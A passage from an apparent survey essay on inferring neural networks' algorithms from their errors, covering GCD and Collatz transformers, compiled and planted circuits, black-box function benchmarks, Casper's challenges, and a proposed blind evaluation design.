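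Together, the rules predict the answer to nearly every pair, including the wrong answers, which is the standard Brown and VanLehn set for a child's subtraction bug. They also predict the accuracy on random pairs. If the network has learned every power of the primes that divide the base $B$, its accuracy should be the total probability of all GCDs built from those primes:

$$\frac{6}{\pi^2}\prod_{p \mid B}\frac{p^2}{p^2-1}.$$

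| Base | Primes dividing it | Answer when the GCD is 15 | Right divisors up to 100 | Measured accuracy | Accuracy from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 81.6% | 81.1% |
| 10 | 2, 5 | 5 | 13 | 84.7% | 84.4% |
| 30 | 2, 3, 5 | 15 | 27 | 94.7% | 95.0% |
| 31 | 31 | 1 | 2 | 61.3% | 60.9% |
| 420 | 2, 3, 5, 7 | 15 | 38 | 96.8% | 97.0% |

The formula in Charton's appendix combines the primes differently from the product above and appears to be a mistake. It predicts 88.6% for base 10 and 80.3% for base 15, but he measured 84.7% and 71.7%. The product gives 84.4% and 71.2%, so his rules fit his data better than they appear to in his table.

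### Why these errors were so informative

Charton had many errors to work with, since the base-10 network gets 87 of the 100 divisors wrong, whereas the modular addition networks made no errors until researchers damaged them. The errors were also consistent, so 1,000 pairs with the same GCD gave one clear answer. The network could answer with any number, so a wrong answer carried more information than a bracket classifier's wrong "balanced". Like the offsets that reveal a modular adder's frequencies, these wrong answers can be interpreted only by comparing them with the right ones, which they always divide.

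Changing the base then tested whether the rule held beyond one base and ruled out other explanations. Frequency does not explain which divisors a network learns, because the base-10 network gets 25 right and 3 wrong, although pairs with GCD 3 are about 69 times as common as pairs with GCD 25. There is also no fixed set of easy divisors, because the base-31 network gets 31 right and 2 wrong. The size of the base does not explain how many divisors a network gets right either. The number drops from 27 in base 30 to 2 in base 31. It is 7 in bases 2, 4 and 1024, which have the same single prime factor even though they differ greatly in size.

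The order in which the network learned divisors is evidence about its algorithm as well as the function it computes. The base-30 network learned 25, 50, 75 and 100 together, after about 50 epochs of 300,000 pairs each. It later learned 8, 24, 40 and 72 together. Pairs with GCD 25 are 16 times as common as pairs with GCD 100, so a network that learned each divisor separately should have taken much longer to learn 100 than 25. The network seems to handle each prime's powers separately and combine the results.

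### Primes that arrive late

The second rule fails if training continues long enough in a large base. After 84 epochs, a base-1000 network correctly predicted the 13 divisors expected from the primes 2 and 5. Its training loss then stayed flat for 100 epochs. Between epochs 188 and 193, its accuracy on pairs with GCD 3 rose from 0.2% to 93%, although 3 does not divide 1000. By epoch 220 it also correctly predicted multiples of 3 such as 6, 12 and 15, for a total of 22 divisors.

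Charton revised the second rule to allow products of the base's prime factors and some small primes. The other two rules still held. An analyst who had stopped at epoch 180 would have described the network correctly at that point but been wrong about how it would behave after more training.

Networks that make fewer errors are also harder to diagnose from those errors. Charton trained networks on many more small numbers and large GCDs, which gave the best results his rules could still explain. In several bases above 1000, these networks got 91 of the 100 divisors right and missed only the nine primes above 53. The errors were the same in these bases, so they no longer showed that the base had mattered.

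### When every divisor is equally common

Another experiment points to a simpler explanation for the third rule than a network that keeps a list of divisors and searches it for the largest one that fits. Charton trained base-10 networks on data in which every GCD from 1 to 100 was equally common. In one of them, accuracy on random pairs fell from 81% to 6% between epochs 266 and 267, while the number of divisors it got right stayed at 14.

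The network was still sorting pairs into the same classes, but the answer it gave for each class kept changing. One class contains every pair whose GCD is divisible by neither 2 nor 5, such as a GCD of 1, 3, 7 or 9. For this class, the network answered 1 at epoch 266, a mix of 11 and 19 at 267, 73 at 268, 7 at 269 and 13 at 270.

In ordinary training data, the smallest member of each class is by far the most common, so a network that sorts pairs into classes and gives the most common answer for each will follow the third rule without comparing divisors. Charton reached the same conclusion, but the errors from ordinary training fit both explanations, so he had to change the training data to tell them apart.

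In base 1000, the rules eventually stopped holding altogether under the same kind of training. By epoch 400, one network gave 18 different answers to pairs with GCD 1, none of them more than 13% of the time. But it kept learning, and by epoch 740 it got 95 of the 100 divisors right.

### From the rules to the last digits

Charton explains the rules by proposing that the network uses the last digits of each number. In base 2, it would count the zeros at the end of each number, take the smaller count $z$ and answer $2^z$. For 8 and 12, which are 1000 and 1100 in binary, the smaller count is 2 and the answer is 4. In base 10, a number is divisible by 4 exactly when its last two digits are 00, 04, 08 and so on up to 96, so the network could compare the last two digits with a list of these endings.

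Part of this follows from the rules. Whether 16 divides a number depends only on its last four decimal digits, and the other divisors in the base-10 rules need no more than that. So if the network obeys the rules, changing the earlier digits can't change its answer. But this is a fact about the function, and several algorithms have the same property. For GCDs up to 100, the base-10 rules amount to a single formula: the answer is the GCD of $k$ and 400, where $k$ is the true GCD. A network could compute it in at least three ways:

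- It could compare the last digits with a list of endings, as Charton proposes.
- It could read each number from left to right, keeping only the remainder after division by 400. At each new digit, it would multiply the remainder by 10, add the digit and reduce again.
- It could apply Euclid's algorithm, which finds a GCD by repeated division with remainder, to the two numbers and 400.

Charton concludes that the method is unrelated to Euclid's algorithm. That is plausible, but the answers alone don't exclude a version that includes 400.

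The small effect of network size makes a short method more likely. In base 30, a one-layer transformer with fewer than 300,000 parameters was 93.3% accurate, and a 24-layer one with 714 million was 93.4% accurate. A single layer can do little repeated division. But LSTMs and GRUs, which could easily keep a running remainder, got between 34 and 38 divisors right in base 420, compared with 38 for the transformer. Similar scores may therefore come from different algorithms, and we can't identify those algorithms from the scores.

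Charton's more specific claim, that networks learn only the divisors they can detect from a number's last two digits, fits his results for bases 210 and 420 but not for smaller bases. In base 10, the network learned both 8 and 16, although testing divisibility by 8 takes three digits and by 16 takes four. In base 30, testing for 8 or 27 takes three digits.

Last digits can't explain the late primes. In base 1000, 1,002 is written 1, 2 and 2,002 is written 2, 2. Both end in the digit 2, but only 1,002 is divisible by 3. A network has to use both digits to tell them apart, for instance by adding them, which works because 1000 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3. When Charton made large GCDs more common in training, a base-30 network learned 29 and 31, and divisibility by these primes also depends on every digit. Rules 1 and 3 hold for these divisors just as they do for 2 and 5, even though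 the network has to use a different method.

### The same approach on a harder function

In *Transformers know more than they can tell*, Charton and Narayanan (2025) later used the approach on transformers they trained to compute the long Collatz step, with a similar result. The step takes an odd number $n$, replaces it with $(3n+1)/2$ until the result is even, and then halves it until the result is odd. Starting from 53, this gives 80, 40, 20, 10 and 5, so the answer is 5.

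The wrong answers again followed rules. In odd bases, about 70% of them were exactly the right answer times a small power of two, such as 2, 4 or 8, because the network had halved too few times. A base-27 network that can handle at most three halvings after a single upward step should answer 10 when given 53.

Unlike with GCDs, networks in all 56 bases learned the same classes of input in the same order. Each class consists of numbers with the same binary ending. That ending can be read from the last digits in base 2 or 32 but not in base 27, yet the base-27 networks sorted the inputs in the same way.

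Charton and Narayanan tested whether the networks might first convert the number to binary. They trained 108 separate networks to convert between bases, and only eight were at least 98% accurate, all of them on easy conversions such as base 4 to base 2. They write that how the odd-base networks find the binary ending "remains a mystery". They give a nearly full account of the function the models compute, including its errors, but not of the algorithms, although their abstract claims "a full account of the algorithms learned by the models". Their result also weakens the argument that GCD networks must use last digits because that is the easy way to find a remainder, since transformers of a similar design evidently have another.

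### What would confirm the account

No published study appears to have traced how a network trained on GCDs computes its answers internally. Later work on the task, such as *Emergent properties with repeated examples* (2024), has also evaluated networks by their outputs. Charton's diagnosis therefore identifies the function the networks compute, including their mistakes, but the algorithm they use remains unconfirmed. Testing the diagnosis shouldn't be hard, because the public code described in *Int2Int* (2025) trains a GCD network as its first worked example.

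Finding the expected quantities inside such a network would not be enough. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers to report a chosen digit of a number $N$ in base $B$. The digit at position $D$ is $\lfloor N/B^D \rfloor \bmod B$, which suggests an algorithm that computes $B^D$, divides $N$ by it, rounds down and takes the remainder modulo $B$. Linear readouts recovered these quantities very accurately from the vector at the token that gives $D$, although some of them were nearly as easy to recover before training.

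Darade and Thorat then patched what the answer positions read from that token, using values from another problem. When the other problem differed only in $N$ or only in $B$, no answers changed. When it differed only in $D$, the network gave the other problem's answer 99.84% of the time. So the answer positions used the token to determine which digit to report and did not use the quotient that was also present there. Likewise, reading the number of final zeros from a GCD network's internal values would not show that the network uses that number.

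A more direct test of the last-digit account would be to block attention to all but the last four digits of each number in a base-10 network. The block would have to apply in every layer, because attention can copy information about earlier digits to the last positions. If the account is right, the network's answers should stay the same, and patching in the last four digits of each number from a pair whose GCD is 20 should then make it answer 20. For comparison, a base-1000 network that has learned to recognize divisibility by 3 should lose that ability when attention to all but the last digit of each number is blocked.

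## Networks built with a known answer, and tests run blind

Scoring Charton's diagnosis still requires someone to reverse-engineer the network first. Researchers can avoid that step by building a network to run a known algorithm.

### Programs compiled into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a program into the weights of a transformer without any training. Users write the program in RASP, a small language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. An operation that changes the value at each position separately becomes an MLP layer. An operation that selects certain positions and averages the values there becomes an attention head. The compiler gives each variable its own directions in the network's vectors, so anyone can look up where the network stores it.

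One of their programs sorts lists that have no repeated numbers. For each number, it counts how many others are smaller. That count gives the number's place in the sorted list, and an attention layer moves the number there. If the list is 3, 3, 7, both 3s get the same place and another place gets no number. A sorter that looks for the next larger number would instead write 3 and then 7. Each mistake follows from the sorter's rule, and the two are easy to tell apart.

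A compiled network makes exactly the mistakes its program makes, apart from small inaccuracies where an MLP layer approximates a numerical function. Lindner and colleagues compiled correct programs, so their networks produce few errors to analyze. But a researcher could just as easily compile a faulty program, such as a bracket checker that only compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets. The network would then have a bug in Brown and Burton's sense, and the researcher would already know what it was.

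Compiled networks look very different from trained ones because most of their weights are zero. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by compressing their vectors into fewer dimensions and training them to keep the same answers and nearly the same values at each layer. The compressed version of a sorting network was almost always right, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's, where 1 means they point the same way. The original had a separate direction for each possible place in the list, while the compressed version seems to store the place as a single number. The program therefore no longer described the network exactly, but the network made hardly any errors that could reveal this.

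### Circuits planted by training

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained networks to contain a chosen circuit. Their collection has 86 small transformers, 85 of them based on Tracr programs. The last uses a simplified circuit from the language model GPT-2 that works out who receives something in a sentence. The training has four parts:

1. Assign each part of the compiled network to a part of the new network, and leave some parts of the new network without a role.
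2. Apply the same activation patch to an assigned part in both networks, and train the new network to give the same output as the compiled one.
3. Do the same with a part that has no role, and train the new network to keep its answer unchanged.
4. Train on ordinary inputs as well, without any patching.

Gupta and colleagues added the third part to an older method. Without it, parts that were supposed to do nothing affected the answers.

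Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main models until each passed both patching tests on every validation example, so these models should make no errors on ordinary inputs. The usual ways to get errors all go beyond what this training guarantees. Parts outside the circuit are constant only on inputs like those in training, so they may start to matter on unusual ones. An unfinished copy of a model has not yet passed the tests. Ablating a part by replacing its output with its average is safe, but setting outputs to zero changed the answers even for parts outside the circuit. Gupta and colleagues say this may mean that the planted circuits are not entirely true, although many researchers already consider zero ablation unreliable.

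Building a faulty program into the network would avoid this problem. The network would then make mistakes on ordinary inputs, where the patching tests can confirm that it runs that program.

So far, researchers have mainly used these models to compare tools for examining the inside of networks. Gupta and colleagues tested five methods for finding circuits and found a clear difference ($p \approx 0.0004$) between two that had looked about equally good on a few hand-analysed circuits.

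### Functions that an investigator can only query

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a language model can describe a function it can only query. The benchmark contains more than 2,000 functions with known definitions. Some work on numbers, some edit strings, some score how closely a word relates to a hidden topic such as road transport, and some look up facts such as a country's capital. The model, acting as an agent, chooses inputs, sees the outputs, revises its guess and finally writes a description. For functions on numbers or strings, it also writes a program.

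A program for a numeric function $f$ passes if its average squared error between −128 and 128 is less than a tenth of the average of $f^2$. A program for a string function must match the function on ten test inputs. To score a description, a second language model picks which of three input–output examples fits it, so random guessing would score 33%. The table shows the results for GPT-4, the best of the four models tested.

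| Functions | What the test scored | Agent alone | Agent given ten examples first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | program | 33% | – |
| Strings | program | 23% | – |
| Strings | description | 82% | – |
| Hidden topics | description | 56% | 89% |
| Facts | description | 78% | 92% |

Overall, the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. The agents tended to start with common words such as "apple" or "dog", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to arachnids. Two of the ten examples were related to the function, so the agent had relevant inputs to start from.

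The agents also missed small regions where a function behaves differently, which matters more for error-based diagnosis. In 15% of the numeric functions, Schwettmann and colleagues replaced the values on part of the domain with noise around the function's mean. Finite corrupted intervals were between 5 and 20 long, or roughly 2% to 8% of the tested range. The prompt told the agent that such an interval might exist and asked for its bounds.

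The scoring rule for programs barely penalises this kind of miss. Suppose a function equals $|x|$ except between 0 and 10, where it is about 64. A program that returns $|x|$ everywhere has an error of about 0.024, far below the limit of 0.1. One of GPT-4's published answers shows the same problem. The function falls from 9.7 to 0.7 between about $x = 4$ and $x = 8$, but GPT-4 reported that it falls between −6 and 0, even though it had queried every whole number in the correct interval. Its program is wrong by about 9 at several points, but its error over the whole range is only about 0.04. A network's mistakes also usually occupy a small part of its inputs, so a description can score well without explaining any of them.

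FIND tests recovery only at the function level, because most of its functions are short scripts, not trained networks. The agents also saw both correct and corrupted outputs, while an error analyst would see mostly mistakes.

GPT-4 is an old model by now, but newer benchmarks of black-box recovery are still far from solved:

- *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025) tested language models on hidden programs, formal languages and equations. Models that only watched examples did poorly. Choosing their own queries helped, but they still fell short of ideal Bayesian inference.
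- *RevengeBench* (2026) asked coding agents to reconstruct game-playing programs from their behaviour. Passive records were often surprisingly informative, and experiments helped only the agents that could design good ones.
- *ChiProgramBench* (2026) asked agents to rebuild 18 hidden hardware circuits from experiments on their pins. Only 12.0% of trials fully succeeded. Telling the agents what the circuit was for raised this only to 14.8%.

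*RevengeBench* suggests that future methods should recover a set of equally plausible programs instead of a single one. The same errors often fit more than one program, as with the two subtraction bugs that both give 35.

### Casper's hidden rules

In February 2023, Stephen Casper of MIT published two trained networks and challenged readers to find the secret rules he had used to label their training data. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both, the second with reservations, and spent about 24 working hours on each. Casper gives the rules in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*.

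The first network sorts images of handwritten digits into two classes. Casper's rule added up the pixel-by-pixel differences between each image and one picture of a 1. Images with a small or large total went into class 1 and the rest into class 0. He gave the picture as a hint but did not release the labels, so nobody could know which images the network got wrong.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges*, started from the network's internal values. When they plotted a layer of 200 neurons in two dimensions, the images formed a V, with class 0 at the corner. They generated images that strongly activate each neuron and found that one arm of the V responded to a 1 and the other to its negative. This suggested the rule. To settle its details, they tried several formulas for similarity and kept the one that best matched the network's answers, with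 96.2% agreement.

Their formula looks different from Casper's. It multiplies each pixel $x_i$ of the image by $c_i - \frac{1}{2}$, where $c_i$ is the matching pixel in the picture of the 1, and adds up the results. But if every pixel is pure black or white (0 or 1), then $|x_i - c_i| = x_i + c_i - 2x_ic_i$, and therefore

$$\sum_i |x_i - c_i| = \sum_i c_i - 2\sum_i x_i\left(c_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

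The first sum on the right is the same for every image, so the two rules can sort an image differently only if it has grey pixels. According to Casper, another person used the hint to find the rule by playing with the model, without looking inside it. Casper regretted giving the hint.

The second network is a one-layer transformer that reads two numbers $x$ and $y$ from 0 to 112 and answers 0 or 1. Casper's rule for the right answer combined three curved or sloping boundaries with a term that depends only on $x$ and jumps irregularly. This time he published the right labels beside the network's. The network was right on 98.6% of the 12,769 pairs, and its mistakes, about 180 in all, were all near curved boundaries.

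Heimersheim and Hobbhahn worked mainly from the weights and internal values. They concluded that the network adds a learned number for $x$ to a learned number for $y$, repeats this with a second set of numbers, and answers 1 only if both totals pass a threshold. A causal scrubbing test of this account preserved 94% of the answers. They did not find Casper's formula and argued that nobody could, because the network had mostly memorised the pattern and filled in the gaps. Casper accepted the solution but objected that it did not explain why the mistakes lie where they do.

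*Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* proposes a different mechanism for the same network. It claims the network looks up a pattern for each value of $x$, such as "0, then 1", and learns roughly where along $y$ the label changes. The network made no mistakes for values of $x$ whose label never changes, and it tended to make the most where the label changes twice. A simple readout recovered $x$ from the network's internal values 100% of the time but $y$ only 78%. An imprecise representation of $y$ would explain why the mistakes are near the boundaries and why the network handles the irregular term well, since that term depends only on $x$. But a network that labels each point like its neighbours should also make mistakes mainly near boundaries, so the errors are consistent with both mechanisms.

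Casper's second challenge also shows that the rule behind the training labels need not be the network's mechanism. A judge who scored guesses against the training rule would have marked Casper's formula correct, even though the network apparently does not compute it.

### Training a network on the errors

In neuroscience, Radmard, Bays and Lengyel (2025, *Setting Up for Failure*) train a network to make the same mistakes as people and animals, then look inside it for predictions about the brain. Their method goes from errors to mechanism without anyone making a diagnosis.

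Radmard and colleagues trained networks on a memory task. A person sees two coloured items in different places, waits, sees a cue for one of the places, and reports the colour that was there. Sometimes people report the other item's colour, which psychologists call a swap error. Swaps are more likely when the two items are close together. Experiments produce too little human data to fit the networks, so the researchers generated artificial responses from a statistical model of swap errors, which they tuned by hand to match known patterns. Some networks learned from data without swaps, some from data with a constant swap rate, and some from data where nearby items were swapped more often.

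Radmard and colleagues compared the networks with published recordings from the prefrontal cortex of two macaques that made swap errors on about 10% of trials in a similar task. In the monkeys, the activity representing the two colours lay in perpendicular planes before the cue and in parallel planes afterwards. Networks trained with a similar share of swap errors reproduced the sharp rise in alignment during the cue. Networks trained only to answer correctly did not, and neither did networks trained with the new method on data without swaps. In a second version of the task, where locations varied, only the networks that swapped nearby items more often than distant ones matched the pattern, although the monkeys had always seen the items in the same two places. The networks also showed signs that swaps arise after the cue, as an earlier study had concluded from the monkeys.

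Networks that differed only in the errors they learned developed different internal patterns, which is good evidence that errors constrain mechanisms. But it doesn't show that the errors determine the mechanism, and the recordings show only part of how the monkeys' brains do the task. Training very different kinds of network on the same errors would test whether they all develop the same pattern.

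### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have given analysts only the errors of a network whose algorithm was already known and scored their diagnosis. The closest work, *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), starts from the mechanism and tests whether circuits found in language models also account for the mistakes those models naturally make. Most of the circuits it tested did not, and often preserved only the correct behaviour. So before using a circuit to score error-based diagnoses, researchers should check that it reproduces the network's errors.

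A blind test would need several networks that do the same task by different mechanisms, with a few training runs for each. Damaged Clock and Pizza networks would be suitable. The organisers, not the analysts, would produce the errors, using the same procedure on every network. They would also train fresh networks, because analysts may have read about the published ones, and those may be in a language model's training data.

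The test should include decoys, which are networks that make the same errors as another network by a different mechanism. The organisers could build them using Radmard and colleagues' idea of training a second network on the first one's answers, including its mistakes. For example, they could train a network with constant attention on the answers of a damaged Clock network, then compare the two on every possible sum. They would then have to reverse-engineer the decoy, which might have memorised the mistakes or found another way to compute them. For such a pair, the best diagnosis is that the errors aren't enough to tell which mechanism produced them.

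The organisers should fix the candidate algorithms before anyone sees the errors, and write each one as a program that predicts a network's wrong answers. The list should include some algorithms that no network in the test uses. It should also include a "none of these" option, because Li, Wattenberg and colleagues found an unplanned third rule in their bracket classifiers. *ChiProgramBench* includes deliberately broken circuits that its tests must reject. The organisers should likewise check that the test inputs separate the candidates, apart from the deliberate decoys.

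Analysts may also guess well without using the errors. *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026) measured this kind of guessing in a test where a language model looked for planted flaws in networks. The researchers gave the model the same instructions without the weights and asked for its best judgment. They also included healthy networks and checked what simple statistics could find. An error-based test could use a similar control by giving one group of analysts the errors and another only the task and the list of candidates. A third group could query the networks freely, which would show how much a fixed set of errors leaves out.

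Each level of recovery needs its own score:

- **Function.** Analysts predict the network's answers on new inputs, and the organisers score the inputs it gets wrong separately. On Casper's transformer, someone who predicted that the network always follows his rule would be right 98.6% of the time and would miss every mistake.
- **Algorithm.** Analysts give each candidate a probability, and their score is the logarithm of the probability they gave the true one. Suppose two candidates make identical errors and are equally common in the test. An analyst who gives each 50% scores $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$. One who always gives 90% to the same candidate averages $\frac{1}{2}(\ln 0.9 + \ln 0.1) \approx -1.20$, which is worse. The score therefore rewards analysts for admitting that the errors can't decide.
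- **Implementation.** Analysts answer questions that an intervention can settle, such as whether a sorting network still works without its second attention layer. If they do no better than the group without errors, the errors carried no usable information about the parts.

The number of networks matters too. With two equally likely algorithms and ten networks, an analyst who guessed at random would get at least eight right about 5.5% of the time and at least nine right about 1% of the time. Ten copies of the same two networks would not be enough, because an analyst who recognised one copy would recognise the rest.
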